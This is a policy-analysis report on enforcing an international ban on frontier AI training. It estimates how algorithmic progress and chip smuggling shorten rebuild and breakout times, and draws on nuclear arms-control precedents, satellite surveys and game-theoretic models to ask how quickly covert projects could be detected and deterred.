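*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known early estimate of algorithmic progress. It compared more than 200 test results from language models built between 2012 and 2023, and found that the computing power needed for a given score had halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, close to the threefold figure that Scher and colleagues use. The table applies the threefold figure to a run of 10²⁶ operations.

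| Years of progress | Operations for the same capability | Time on 10,000 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 289 days | 7.9 years | 7,900 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 96 days | 2.6 years | 2,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 days | 322 days | 880 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 11 days | 107 days | 290 |

The project needs one twenty-seventh of the original computing power after three years, and less than 10²⁴ operations after a little more than four. A training cap set at that level, like MIRI's, would then no longer rule out the capability.

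The rate is quite uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. Over three years, the saving could therefore range from 6-fold to about 150-fold, and the run on 10,000 chips could take anywhere from seven weeks down to two days.

Their early estimate also measured how well models predict text, which is only part of what a ban would cover. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many different tests into a common scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never given the same tests. Its estimates of the rate of progress were somewhat faster than those in the earlier work, but broadly consistent with them.

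Cheaper hardware adds to the saving. In a projection from the GPT-4 period, the think tank CNAS expected the cost of training a model of given capability to fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year. If methods improve threefold each year, they account for a factor of 243 over five years, which leaves a factor of about four to come from hardware.

Recent evidence suggests that methods are still improving quickly. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall AI progress to better methods, and McCandlish credits many recent gains to better algorithms. Nesov thinks methods that became available in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. If that guess is right, someone who knew these methods could now reproduce Fable 5 with 10²⁶ operations instead of 3 × 10²⁶.

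### Why a small project might gain less

A project with few chips may not be able to match the threefold yearly gain at the frontier. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold improvement that the work of Ho and colleagues implied for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without important innovations and found that these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature contributed another factor of less than ten.

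They then compared the transformer with the older network design it replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. When they extrapolated this growth to frontier scale, they could explain a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, most of it from the move to transformers.

For small models, then, all the innovations together improved efficiency less than 100-fold in eleven years, or about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, three years of progress would reduce a small project's computing needs by a factor of 3.5 instead of 27. This slower rate is less reassuring about a rebuild than it seems, because anyone who rebuilds a frontier model already has the transformer. The finding matters more for future methods. If the next big gains also appear mainly in large runs, a project without enough computing power for such runs will miss most of them.

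Small tests can also lead a team to choose the wrong method. Suppose method A is three times as efficient as the old training method at any size. Method B is only twice as efficient as the old method in a run of 10²⁰ operations, but this multiple grows by half with every tenfold increase in size. A team testing at 10²⁰ operations would choose A, even though B would be about 23 times as efficient as the old method at 10²⁶.

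On the other hand, small experiments have produced many of the methods that frontier developers use. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, added up the computing power used for the experiments in the papers that introduced the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher reports that about half of the innovations needed fewer than 8 H100e, or around 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s can perform 10²¹ operations in under four days. Both figures are below MIRI's limits for unmonitored chips and unapproved training.

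Barnett's method probably underestimates the computing power needed to find a useful innovation. It counts only the experiments in papers about ideas that succeeded, so it leaves out similar ideas that failed and the larger tests that Meta and DeepSeek may have run before adopting the successful ones.

Many ideas that do well in small tests fail in large ones, so finding out whether a method works may take much more computing power than inventing it. A team with 20 ideas might test each one with 10²¹ operations, then try the best five with 10²⁴ each, a hundredth of a 10²⁶-operation run. With 16 H100s, the small tests would take about five weeks and the large ones 25 years. With 10,000 H100s, the large tests would take about two weeks.

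A rebuild could skip many large-scale tests because other developers have already run them. For example, the methods published for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are known to work in large models. The need for large tests is a much bigger obstacle to a small project that has to rediscover secret methods, or to one trying to go beyond the old frontier.

### Whether capabilities would jump after a halt

Some critics of pauses worry about "overhang", meaning that chips and methods keep improving during a halt, so developers could make a sudden leap when they resume. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training leads to such a leap only if someone evades the limit or suddenly removes it, and if developers can catch up with where they would have been without it. A covert project meets the first condition by definition.

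AI Impacts describes two extreme views of how a developer would catch up after a halt. On one view, progress follows an underlying curve, and the developer returns to that curve as soon as it is allowed to train again. On the other, progress resumes at the old rate, so a two-year halt leaves the developer two years behind. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie between these views but doesn't say where, and it doubts that there is a good historical parallel.

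Recent growth rates give an idea of the largest possible jump in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods) after a halt. The AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the total stock grew at that rate during a two-year halt and methods improved threefold a year, effective computing power would grow about 56-fold. In normal times, the computing power used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year and methods improve threefold, so effective computing power grows about 14-fold a year. The jump after the halt would therefore equal about a year and a half of normal progress.

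| What keeps improving during a two-year halt | Gain in effective computing power | Equivalent in normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| Neither chips nor methods | None | None |
| Chips only | 6-fold | 8 months |
| Methods only | 9-fold | 10 months |
| Both | 56-fold | 18 months |

If chips and methods both kept improving during a ban, a developer that resumed openly could recover up to 18 of the 24 months in its first big run. A covert project with a fixed number of hidden chips would benefit only from the better methods, which are worth 10 months. If the ban froze both chips and methods, neither the open developer nor the covert project would gain anything.

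A real jump would probably be smaller. AI Impacts notes that developers learn from each training run, so a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if they had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. A halt would also interrupt the AI product revenue that pays for more chips, the new capabilities that attract investors and staff, and the help that better models give to research. If investors left during a halt, the stock of chips would grow more slowly than in the table.

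These objections apply less to a rebuild. A violator that wants only the old capability doesn't need a training run larger than any before it. After two years of improvement in both chips and methods, it would need one fifty-sixth of the share of the world's computing power that the original run used. In Gan's model, too, catch-up time falls during a pause because computing power grows.

One reader of the AI Impacts post argued that people often use "overhang" to mean something else, the gap between the number of chips needed to train a model and the number needed to run it. The reader guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and about 8 to run each copy, so the training chips could have run about 1,250 copies. The gap grows with model size. A model three times as large takes about nine times as much computing power to train, because it also needs more data, but only three times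 as much to run. A halt that stopped training but left the chips in place would therefore do little to limit how many copies someone with stolen or saved weights could run.

### What a six-week training delay achieves

In late November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Smaller-scale research continued. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that this postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the true postponement is slightly longer. The 2 to 3 day estimate implies that Anthropic makes up about 95 percent of the lost time.

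*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That judgement and the estimate of 2 to 3 days can both be right, because six weeks is a large part of a company's lead over its rivals, but most of the work behind future capabilities continues while one large run waits. The estimate is also a forecast from a model about capabilities that nobody has reached yet, so it doesn't show how long a similar pause would delay a rebuild.

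The same model gives longer delays for rules that affect research directly. If Anthropic always waited 14 days before using a new model for AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei has suggested for legislation, would delay it by about two months.

Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a hypothetical example in which a company reduces the share it spends on making models more capable from 66 percent to 20 percent. As a rough estimate, using the formula Tadepalli uses, this would slow progress in methods by about 40 percent for as long as the cap lasted, with the same researchers and total number of chips.

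## How soon a secret rebuild would be noticed

The more chips a covert project runs, the easier it is to find. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. At that rate, each chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a project with 500,000 chips would use as much as the homes of a large city, and one with 16 chips as much as the homes on a short street. Other governments would probably suspect the large project within a year or two, but they might never notice the small one unless someone in the project told them.

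### Which signs shrink with the project

Inspectors could look for missing chips, new buildings, unusual power use, purchases of specialised equipment, experts who have changed jobs or disappeared, and insiders willing to talk. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* adds building permits, requests for grid connections, job adverts and water use, much of which is public in the United States. A government controls most of these records in its own country, so they are more useful against companies and small groups than against states.

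A smaller project is harder to notice because it needs less building space, cooling equipment, power and staff. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. Small facilities look like ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings to check.

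Records of new chips don't have this weakness, because inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building, no matter how small the project that wanted it was. If they did this well, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the ban.

The behaviour of specialists can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. This sign would be less useful under a ban on AI research, since nearly everyone would stop publishing. Inspectors would instead have to look for former researchers with no visible job.

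It is hard to estimate how soon an insider would talk. If each member of a project had a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it in any year, a project with 1,000 people would have a 63 percent chance of exposure within a year, one with 100 people a 10 percent chance, and one with ten people a 1 percent chance. But the one in 1,000 rate is an assumption, and Soviet history suggests that it could be hundreds of times too high for a closed state.

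### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the inspection systems for nuclear test bans, limits on American and Soviet weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure, though some weaker earlier systems failed.

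The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, told each other where their weapons were and checked each other's reports with satellites and visits. Baker found only one accusation of serious secret cheating across the three treaties with extensive inspections. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of developing and flight-testing a banned missile, and Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate in that case. But neither side seems to have tried to build far more long-range weapons than the treaties permitted, so nobody knows whether inspectors would have caught such an attempt.

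Nuclear weapons also have to be tested, and the tests are easy to detect. A network of about 300 sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. A large training run uses a lot of power and produces a lot of heat, but so does permitted work in any big data centre.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has a more mixed record. Under its original agreements, inspectors mainly checked sites that governments had declared. This worked well at those sites, where no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret sites that the inspectors missed. Baker cites experts who say that negotiators had assumed intelligence agencies would find and report such sites, and thought it politically impossible to give inspectors wider access.

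Since the late 1990s, many countries have accepted additional agreements that let IAEA inspectors visit suspicious places at 24 hours' notice. Baker knows of no state that has tried to build or run a secret plant for nuclear fuel under these agreements, so they are nearly untested. The IAEA still gets most of its leads on secret sites from national intelligence agencies. Ruling out such sites also takes a long time. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had accepted the agreements.

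The secret weapons programmes that early inspections missed all came to light or ended before they produced a bomb. That was partly because a bomb takes years to develop. Inspectors of an AI ban would have much less time if a rebuild took months.

### Iraq and the Soviet biological programme

Iraq began secret work on enriching uranium in about 1982, after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the research centre at Tuwaitha, where part of the programme occupied buildings next to the ones they inspected. They discovered the programme only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to accept far more intrusive inspections. A defector described the enrichment equipment, and inspectors photographed trucks carrying some of it away. According to Baker, Iraq had come close to developing a nuclear weapon.

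The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. About a year later it set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that developed diseases such as anthrax and plague as weapons. The convention had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a violation, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible for years.

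In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. British and American experts visited four of its sites in January 1991, but Soviet officials still denied everything. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

| Programme | Secret work began | Exposed | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi nuclear weapons | About 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | Defeat in war, followed by intrusive inspections and a defector's account |
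| Soviet biological weapons | About 1973 | 1989 to Western governments, 1992 to the public | 16 to 19 years | A defector, then an admission by a new government |

Biopreparat employed roughly 30,000 people at its height. If it had been that size throughout, its staff would have worked nearly half a million person-years before a senior insider reached the West and revealed the program. Most employees knew only part of the work, and very few could leave the country. A large staff therefore doesn't guarantee an early leak from a closed state.

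These are two of the worst known failures, so they don't show how long a typical programme stays secret. Any list of known cases also leaves out programmes that nobody ever discovered.

### How inspectors could check an AI ban

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by the access they require. Governments can use some of them without the monitored country's permission. Others require that country to admit inspectors, or require an agreement about chips.

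*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks that work largely independently, so one layer can catch a violation that another misses.

| Layer | What inspectors could learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What each chip has been doing | Some features are common, but they are not yet secure enough |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Needs development, but could be added to existing chips |
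| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all of the chips' activity | Needs development, but could be added to existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know about violations | Usable now |
| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts agree | Usable now |
| National intelligence | What spying and intercepted messages reveal | Usable now |

The three technical layers would mostly oversee chips that inspectors had already located, so they would be best at catching a company that misused a declared data centre. To find a hidden one, governments would depend more on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Baker and colleagues consider these methods usable but are unsure of their effectiveness. They designed the whole system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which leaves out small groups.

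Scher also expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the best ways of finding covert projects. America's financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar programme for AI could offer asylum to informants and their families, which might matter more than money to someone in a closed state.

Several of Scher's other proposals have precedents in arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to interview staff. It also lets a member demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member country, which the host has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, so it is unclear whether a powerful country would comply.

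Scher suggests resident auditors for known AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at an AI company might have a harder job, because forbidden research can look like permitted research. AI tools could screen the company's code for forbidden methods, but auditors would need a way to confirm that they had received all of it. Auditors could also test the company's models and investigate any improvement that the permitted work didn't explain.

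Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately if governments let them in. Chips that report their own location would make some of these visits unnecessary, but manufacturers would probably have to make the chips harder to tamper with first.

Ways to verify what the chips are computing will take longer to develop. In July 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about the work done in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. That estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that AI methods would improve quickly and that inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Until the technology is ready, inspectors could more crudely cut the power to any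 chips whose use they can't verify and then check that the chips stay off, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out.

Without cooperation, governments would know much less. Harack and colleagues think one state can learn the broad outline of another's spending on chips and power, but can't reliably tell what its computers are doing. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring AI computing power, which suggests it considers their current methods inadequate.

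### Chips that nobody has accounted for

Governments would start a ban without knowing where many of the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. However, Epoch AI had identified the sites of only about 15 percent of the chips. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments with access to company records should be able to locate many more.

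Large numbers of chips can be diverted even when a government is trying to control them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. It is more than the 500,000 H100e that the covert project has in one branch of Plan A. As a share of the world total, it is about twice the most that Plan A estimates China could probably divert.

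Epoch AI started from court cases and press reports describing almost 300,000 H100e of missing or diverted chips. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators uncover 10 to 80 percent of diverted chips. That range is so wide that the result is partly a guess, but Epoch AI also made a separate estimate from the number of dealers in China and how much they sell. The two methods gave similar central figures of 530,000 and 700,000 H100e. For 2024 alone, CNAS (2025) estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

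Some cases became public fairly quickly. In the largest, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. They alleged that $510 million of servers had reached China in April and May 2025, and the charges were public within about a year. The government had blocked some shipments long before announcing the charges, so officials may know about a violation well before anyone else does. In October 2026 federal authorities arrested the owner of a California company over another $300 million of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

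Comparing simple counts can expose a problem. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference doesn't prove that the other chips went to China. Customs records can also reveal a mismatch. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This comparison came out nearly nine months after the period ended, which would be slow for a ban meant to stop a rebuild that takes a year.

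On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang thought the chips were diverted after Nvidia sold them to computer makers. He told senators that it was hard to know who the final users were because they weren't Nvidia's customers. Nvidia has introduced a system called Fleet Intelligence to help verify where its chips are, but Huang said some customers and countries might not accept it.

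A ban that China joined could work better than export controls. China doesn't forbid the sale of smuggled American chips, and American officials can't freely inspect its data centres. Under a joint ban, inspectors could count the chips there, and governments could make location checks compulsory. They would still have to find the chips smuggled earlier, and the manufacturer's records would often list the wrong country for those.

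### What satellite surveys can find

Satellite images are most useful while a data centre is under construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the developer's announcements. In April 2025 the developer said the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month shows unfinished foundations. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, so analysts often have more than a year to notice a new one.

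However, they have to know where to look. The earliest image of the Ajman site, taken five months before the developer announced the project, shows only two fenced construction yards and some storage units, with nothing to identify a data centre. The study concludes that such images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres or monitoring what happens in a finished one.

Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its size from its cooling equipment and electrical substations. For xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, which has about 200,000 chips, Epoch AI's method gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300. Epoch AI warns that actual cooling capacity can be twice or half its estimate, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI also expects to miss some obscure sites, and notes that many data centres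 below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power.

Epoch AI's survey now covers 96 AI data centres with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. The companies it tracks mostly announce their projects and apply for permits, so its success is weak evidence of how quickly analysts would find a site that a state wanted to keep secret.

### Which violators others would notice first

Nobody has published good estimates of how long it would take to detect each kind of violator. The last row of the table is a rough judgement, and it assumes that governments have set up inspections and are tracking new chips.

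| | State with 500,000 hidden chips | Company under monitoring | Group with 24 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use | About 650 megawatts | Already known to inspectors | About 31 kilowatts |
| Satellite images | Useful, especially during construction | Of little extra use | Of no use |
| Chip records | Large gaps in sales and stock records | Inspectors can count the chips | Useful mainly for chips bought after the ban began |
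| Insiders | Many, but they may be unable to speak | Many, with auditors nearby | Very few |
| Time until others suspect a violation | Perhaps one to two years | Perhaps weeks to months | Possibly never |

A state that built a new data centre for 500,000 chips would need more than twice as much power as Colossus. Rival intelligence agencies would probably notice construction on that scale before training began. If the state instead used a finished building it had never declared, the agencies would have to rely on chip records, power use and insiders, and the search could take much longer.

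Suspicion might also come years before proof, as it did after Sverdlovsk. Data centres have many ordinary uses, so an image of one is weak evidence of forbidden AI work. Requiring states to declare every large cluster would help, because inspectors would only have to show that a state had left one out.

A monitored company is easier to catch if the checks are frequent enough. The IAEA inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn it into a weapon. With the 90-day register updates in MIRI's draft, a training run of 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 H100s would span at least three updates. On 100,000 H100s, the same run would take 29 days and could fall between two updates, so large data centres need continuous monitoring.

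Whether anyone notices a group with a few dozen chips depends almost entirely on its members, its purchases and its discretion. Scher considers clusters of about eight H100 equivalents effectively undetectable, although some people who break the rules for ideological reasons might publish their results. A group with 24 H100s could do little at first, because a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 330 years. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year and worked equally well on a small cluster, after five years the group could train a model of the same capability in about 16 months.

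## What the time available means for enforcing a ban

Other governments can enforce a ban only if they find a violation and respond to it before the violator finishes. In the notation of Gan, this means

*D* + *ℓ* < *T*

where *D* is the time to detect the violation, *ℓ* is the time to carry out a response, and *T* is the violator's catch-up or breakout time. Suppose inspectors need six months to find a project and two to confirm what it is, and governments then need one month to agree on a response and two to carry it out. Those 11 months are just short enough against a rival that needs 12. They are too long against the same rival a year into a pause, when it needs only 8.6 months in Gan's catch-up model.

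Whether other states have enough time to respond also depends on which capability the ban is meant to prevent. A state with 500,000 hidden chips might regain an old capability within months, while other states might take one or two years even to suspect it. If that state needed another decade to reach superintelligence, the others would still have years to respond.

### How the Iran deal was meant to buy a year

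The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers is the best-known agreement designed around breakout time, which in this case was the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Iran already knew how to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that a bomb needs, so negotiators tried to keep its breakout time at a year or more rather than make a bomb impossible.

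The 2015 Iran nuclear deal limited the equipment and material that determine how quickly Iran could produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, Iran could install 6,104 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and use 5,060 of them for enrichment. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas.

The year covered only making the material for a bomb. American intelligence agencies thought Iran would also need about a year to build the rest of the bomb, but it could do both at once. The calculation also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although the same agencies thought it was more likely to use secret ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

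| Date | Event | Time to produce material for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | The limits take effect | At least a year |
| May 2018 | President Trump announces that the United States is leaving | At least a year |
| July 2019 | Inspectors begin to confirm that Iran is exceeding the limits | Falling |
| February 2021 | Iran ends the deal's extra monitoring | Falling |
| March 2022 | An American official gives a new estimate | As little as a week |
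| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb Iran's enrichment plants, and inspectors leave | Unclear |
| September 2025 | UN sanctions return | Unclear |

*An Obituary for the JCPOA* (Tabaar, 2025) dates the effective end of the deal to 28 September 2025, when sanctions returned. That was more than six years after inspectors confirmed the first breaches. The inspectors had noticed in time, but governments had not agreed on a response that restored the limits. A longer breakout time might not have helped, especially after the deal's most powerful member had left.

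The lost year was also hard to restore. American officials estimated that even if Iran returned to the old limits, it would need less than a year to break out, because it had learned to run better centrifuges. A country caught breaking an AI ban would likewise keep the methods it had learned, even if inspectors took its chips.

### Setting an AI ban by breakout time

A proposal published in September 2026 would set the limits of an AI ban in a similar way. Governments would choose a permitted level from which even a skilled and well-funded team would need a long time to reach dangerous capabilities. The proposal counts AI as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. The permitted level would have to be well below both capabilities, because each better model speeds up work on the next. Going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to dangerous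 capabilities could take less time than going from 60 to 80 percent.

The proposal recommends aiming for a breakout time of two to three years so that the actual time is at least one year, which is meant to give slow-moving institutions time to react. The margin is needed because the actual time could fall well short of the target. Aiming for three years might yield only one, and aiming for one might yield only four months.

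Meeting that target would mean undoing some recent progress. The author thinks fully self-improving AI was only one to two years away in September 2026, and proposes destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Governments could also lower the permitted capability level or the number of chips anyone may hold. The author suggests that allowing GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might give the same breakout time as allowing the weaker Fable 5.0 with twice as many.

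If Gan's square-root rule for research capacity is right, gaining much time by cutting chips would require very large cuts. Doubling the breakout time would take a fourfold cut, and raising it from one year to three would take a ninefold cut. Destroying weights also gains only limited time, because anyone can start again from the best open-weight model, which Gan puts six to eight months behind the frontier.

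The limits would also change during the ban. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority might order the destruction of the most capable permitted model and allow only its predecessor. If someone released an open-weight model above the permitted level, the authority could reduce chip holdings. Changing the limits is sensible in principle, since a fixed limit becomes weaker as methods improve, but governments and companies would have to give up valuable property every time, often because of something a stranger had done. That could make the ban hard to sustain, given that Iran and its negotiating partners couldn't preserve even an agreement whose limits were known years in advance.

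### Whether anyone can measure breakout time

Analysts could calculate a breakout time for Iran because inspectors could count its centrifuges and weigh its uranium. Nobody has a comparable formula for AI. Miles Brundage, who writes about AI policy, thinks some important steps might take only hours or even seconds, while the most dangerous activities might take months or more (*Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*).

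The available forecasts are very uncertain. Gan cites forecasts of the time from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Their medians range from 9 to 18 months and their 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so each forecast's 90th percentile is at least 2.4 times its median.

If the forecasts are equally uncertain in the other direction, there is a 10 percent chance that rebuilding would take less than the median divided by 2.4. To be 90 percent confident of having at least a year, governments would then need to aim for a median of about 29 months, which is within the proposed two to three years. If the ratio were five, they would need to aim for five years. The proposed target is therefore reasonable only if the forecasts are about as accurate as the most favourable reading of them suggests.

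According to the proposal, AI will be harder to predict than uranium enrichment, in which every pound takes the same work and half a bomb's worth does nothing to speed up the other half. But enrichment also speeds up near the end. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to as much as 60 percent, which would need relatively little further work to reach weapons grade. Its breakout time depended mostly on what it already had before the final stage of enrichment. This supports the proposal's main idea, that the permitted level matters more than the forbidden one.

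A breakout estimate can be too short if its endpoint comes before the real danger. The Arms Control Association considers it very unlikely that Iran would have broken out to make a single bomb, so an estimate based on one bomb made the danger seem closer than it was. An AI project might likewise need more time to turn a dangerous model into a usable advantage. But an estimate based on declared chips would be too long if the state had hidden others.

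An American official told the Congressional Research Service that breakout time was "a useful metric to help quantify" negotiating goals. It could serve the same purpose in negotiating an AI treaty, but the treaty itself would still have to limit things that inspectors can check, such as chips, training runs and the models people may use.

### How much monitoring it takes to deter a violation

Governments can deter violations without being certain to catch every one, as long as the risk of being caught is high enough. Gan calculates how high that risk must be in a game between two countries, a leader and a follower, which can each pause or secretly advance. A country gets 2.5 points if both pause, 3.2 if it advances and its rival doesn't respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it pauses while its rival advances.

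Monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of *m* a month. A cheat has to avoid one for the whole response window, *w* months, and its chance of doing so is e^(−*mw*). If inspectors find it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up racing. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

(1 − e^(−*mw*)) × 1.0 + e^(−*mw*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

Solving for *m* gives

*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

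Here *ξ* measures the temptation to cheat. With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. At that rate, 32 percent of violations would come to light in time. This is just enough to deter cheating, because a violator would lose 1.5 points if caught and gain only 0.7 if it succeeded.

A government worried about catastrophe might not accept such odds. If the other country cheated anyway, through overconfidence or because it valued winning more than Gan assumes, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. Holding its chance of success to 10 percent would require an *m* of ln(10)/12, or about 0.19, which is six times as much monitoring.

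Monitoring also has to be worthwhile for each country. In Gan's example, it lowers a country's payoff by 27 points for each unit of *m*, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 points more than a race, so neither country would accept more than 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, a cheat with a 12-month window would still succeed about half the time. The loss per unit of *m* would have to fall by about 70 percent before both countries would accept enough monitoring to meet the 10 percent standard.

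### Why cooperation ends at month 18.9

The response window shrinks as computing power grows, so monitoring has to find violations faster. The fourth column below applies the 10 percent standard to Gan's windows.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month to deter cheating | Findings per month to hold success to 10% | Value of cooperating, after paying for deterrence |
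|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.19 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 0.22 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 0.27 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.32 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Both countries would rather race once the value in the last column falls below 1.0, the value of a race. This happens at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that date, but neither country would think it worthwhile.

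The date moves a long way when Gan changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| Restarting takes one month instead of none | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
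| The leader would get 55 percent of the control after a race instead of half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never works |

Shared safety research helps by making the pause safer, and so more valuable to both countries. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible even with a follower that has as much computing power as the leader.

Gan doesn't include a freeze on chips in these results, but a freeze would probably help most, because the follower's window would stop shrinking. Plan A's five-year pause would last much longer than 18.9 months while the supply of chips kept growing, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or some other way to keep both countries in the agreement.

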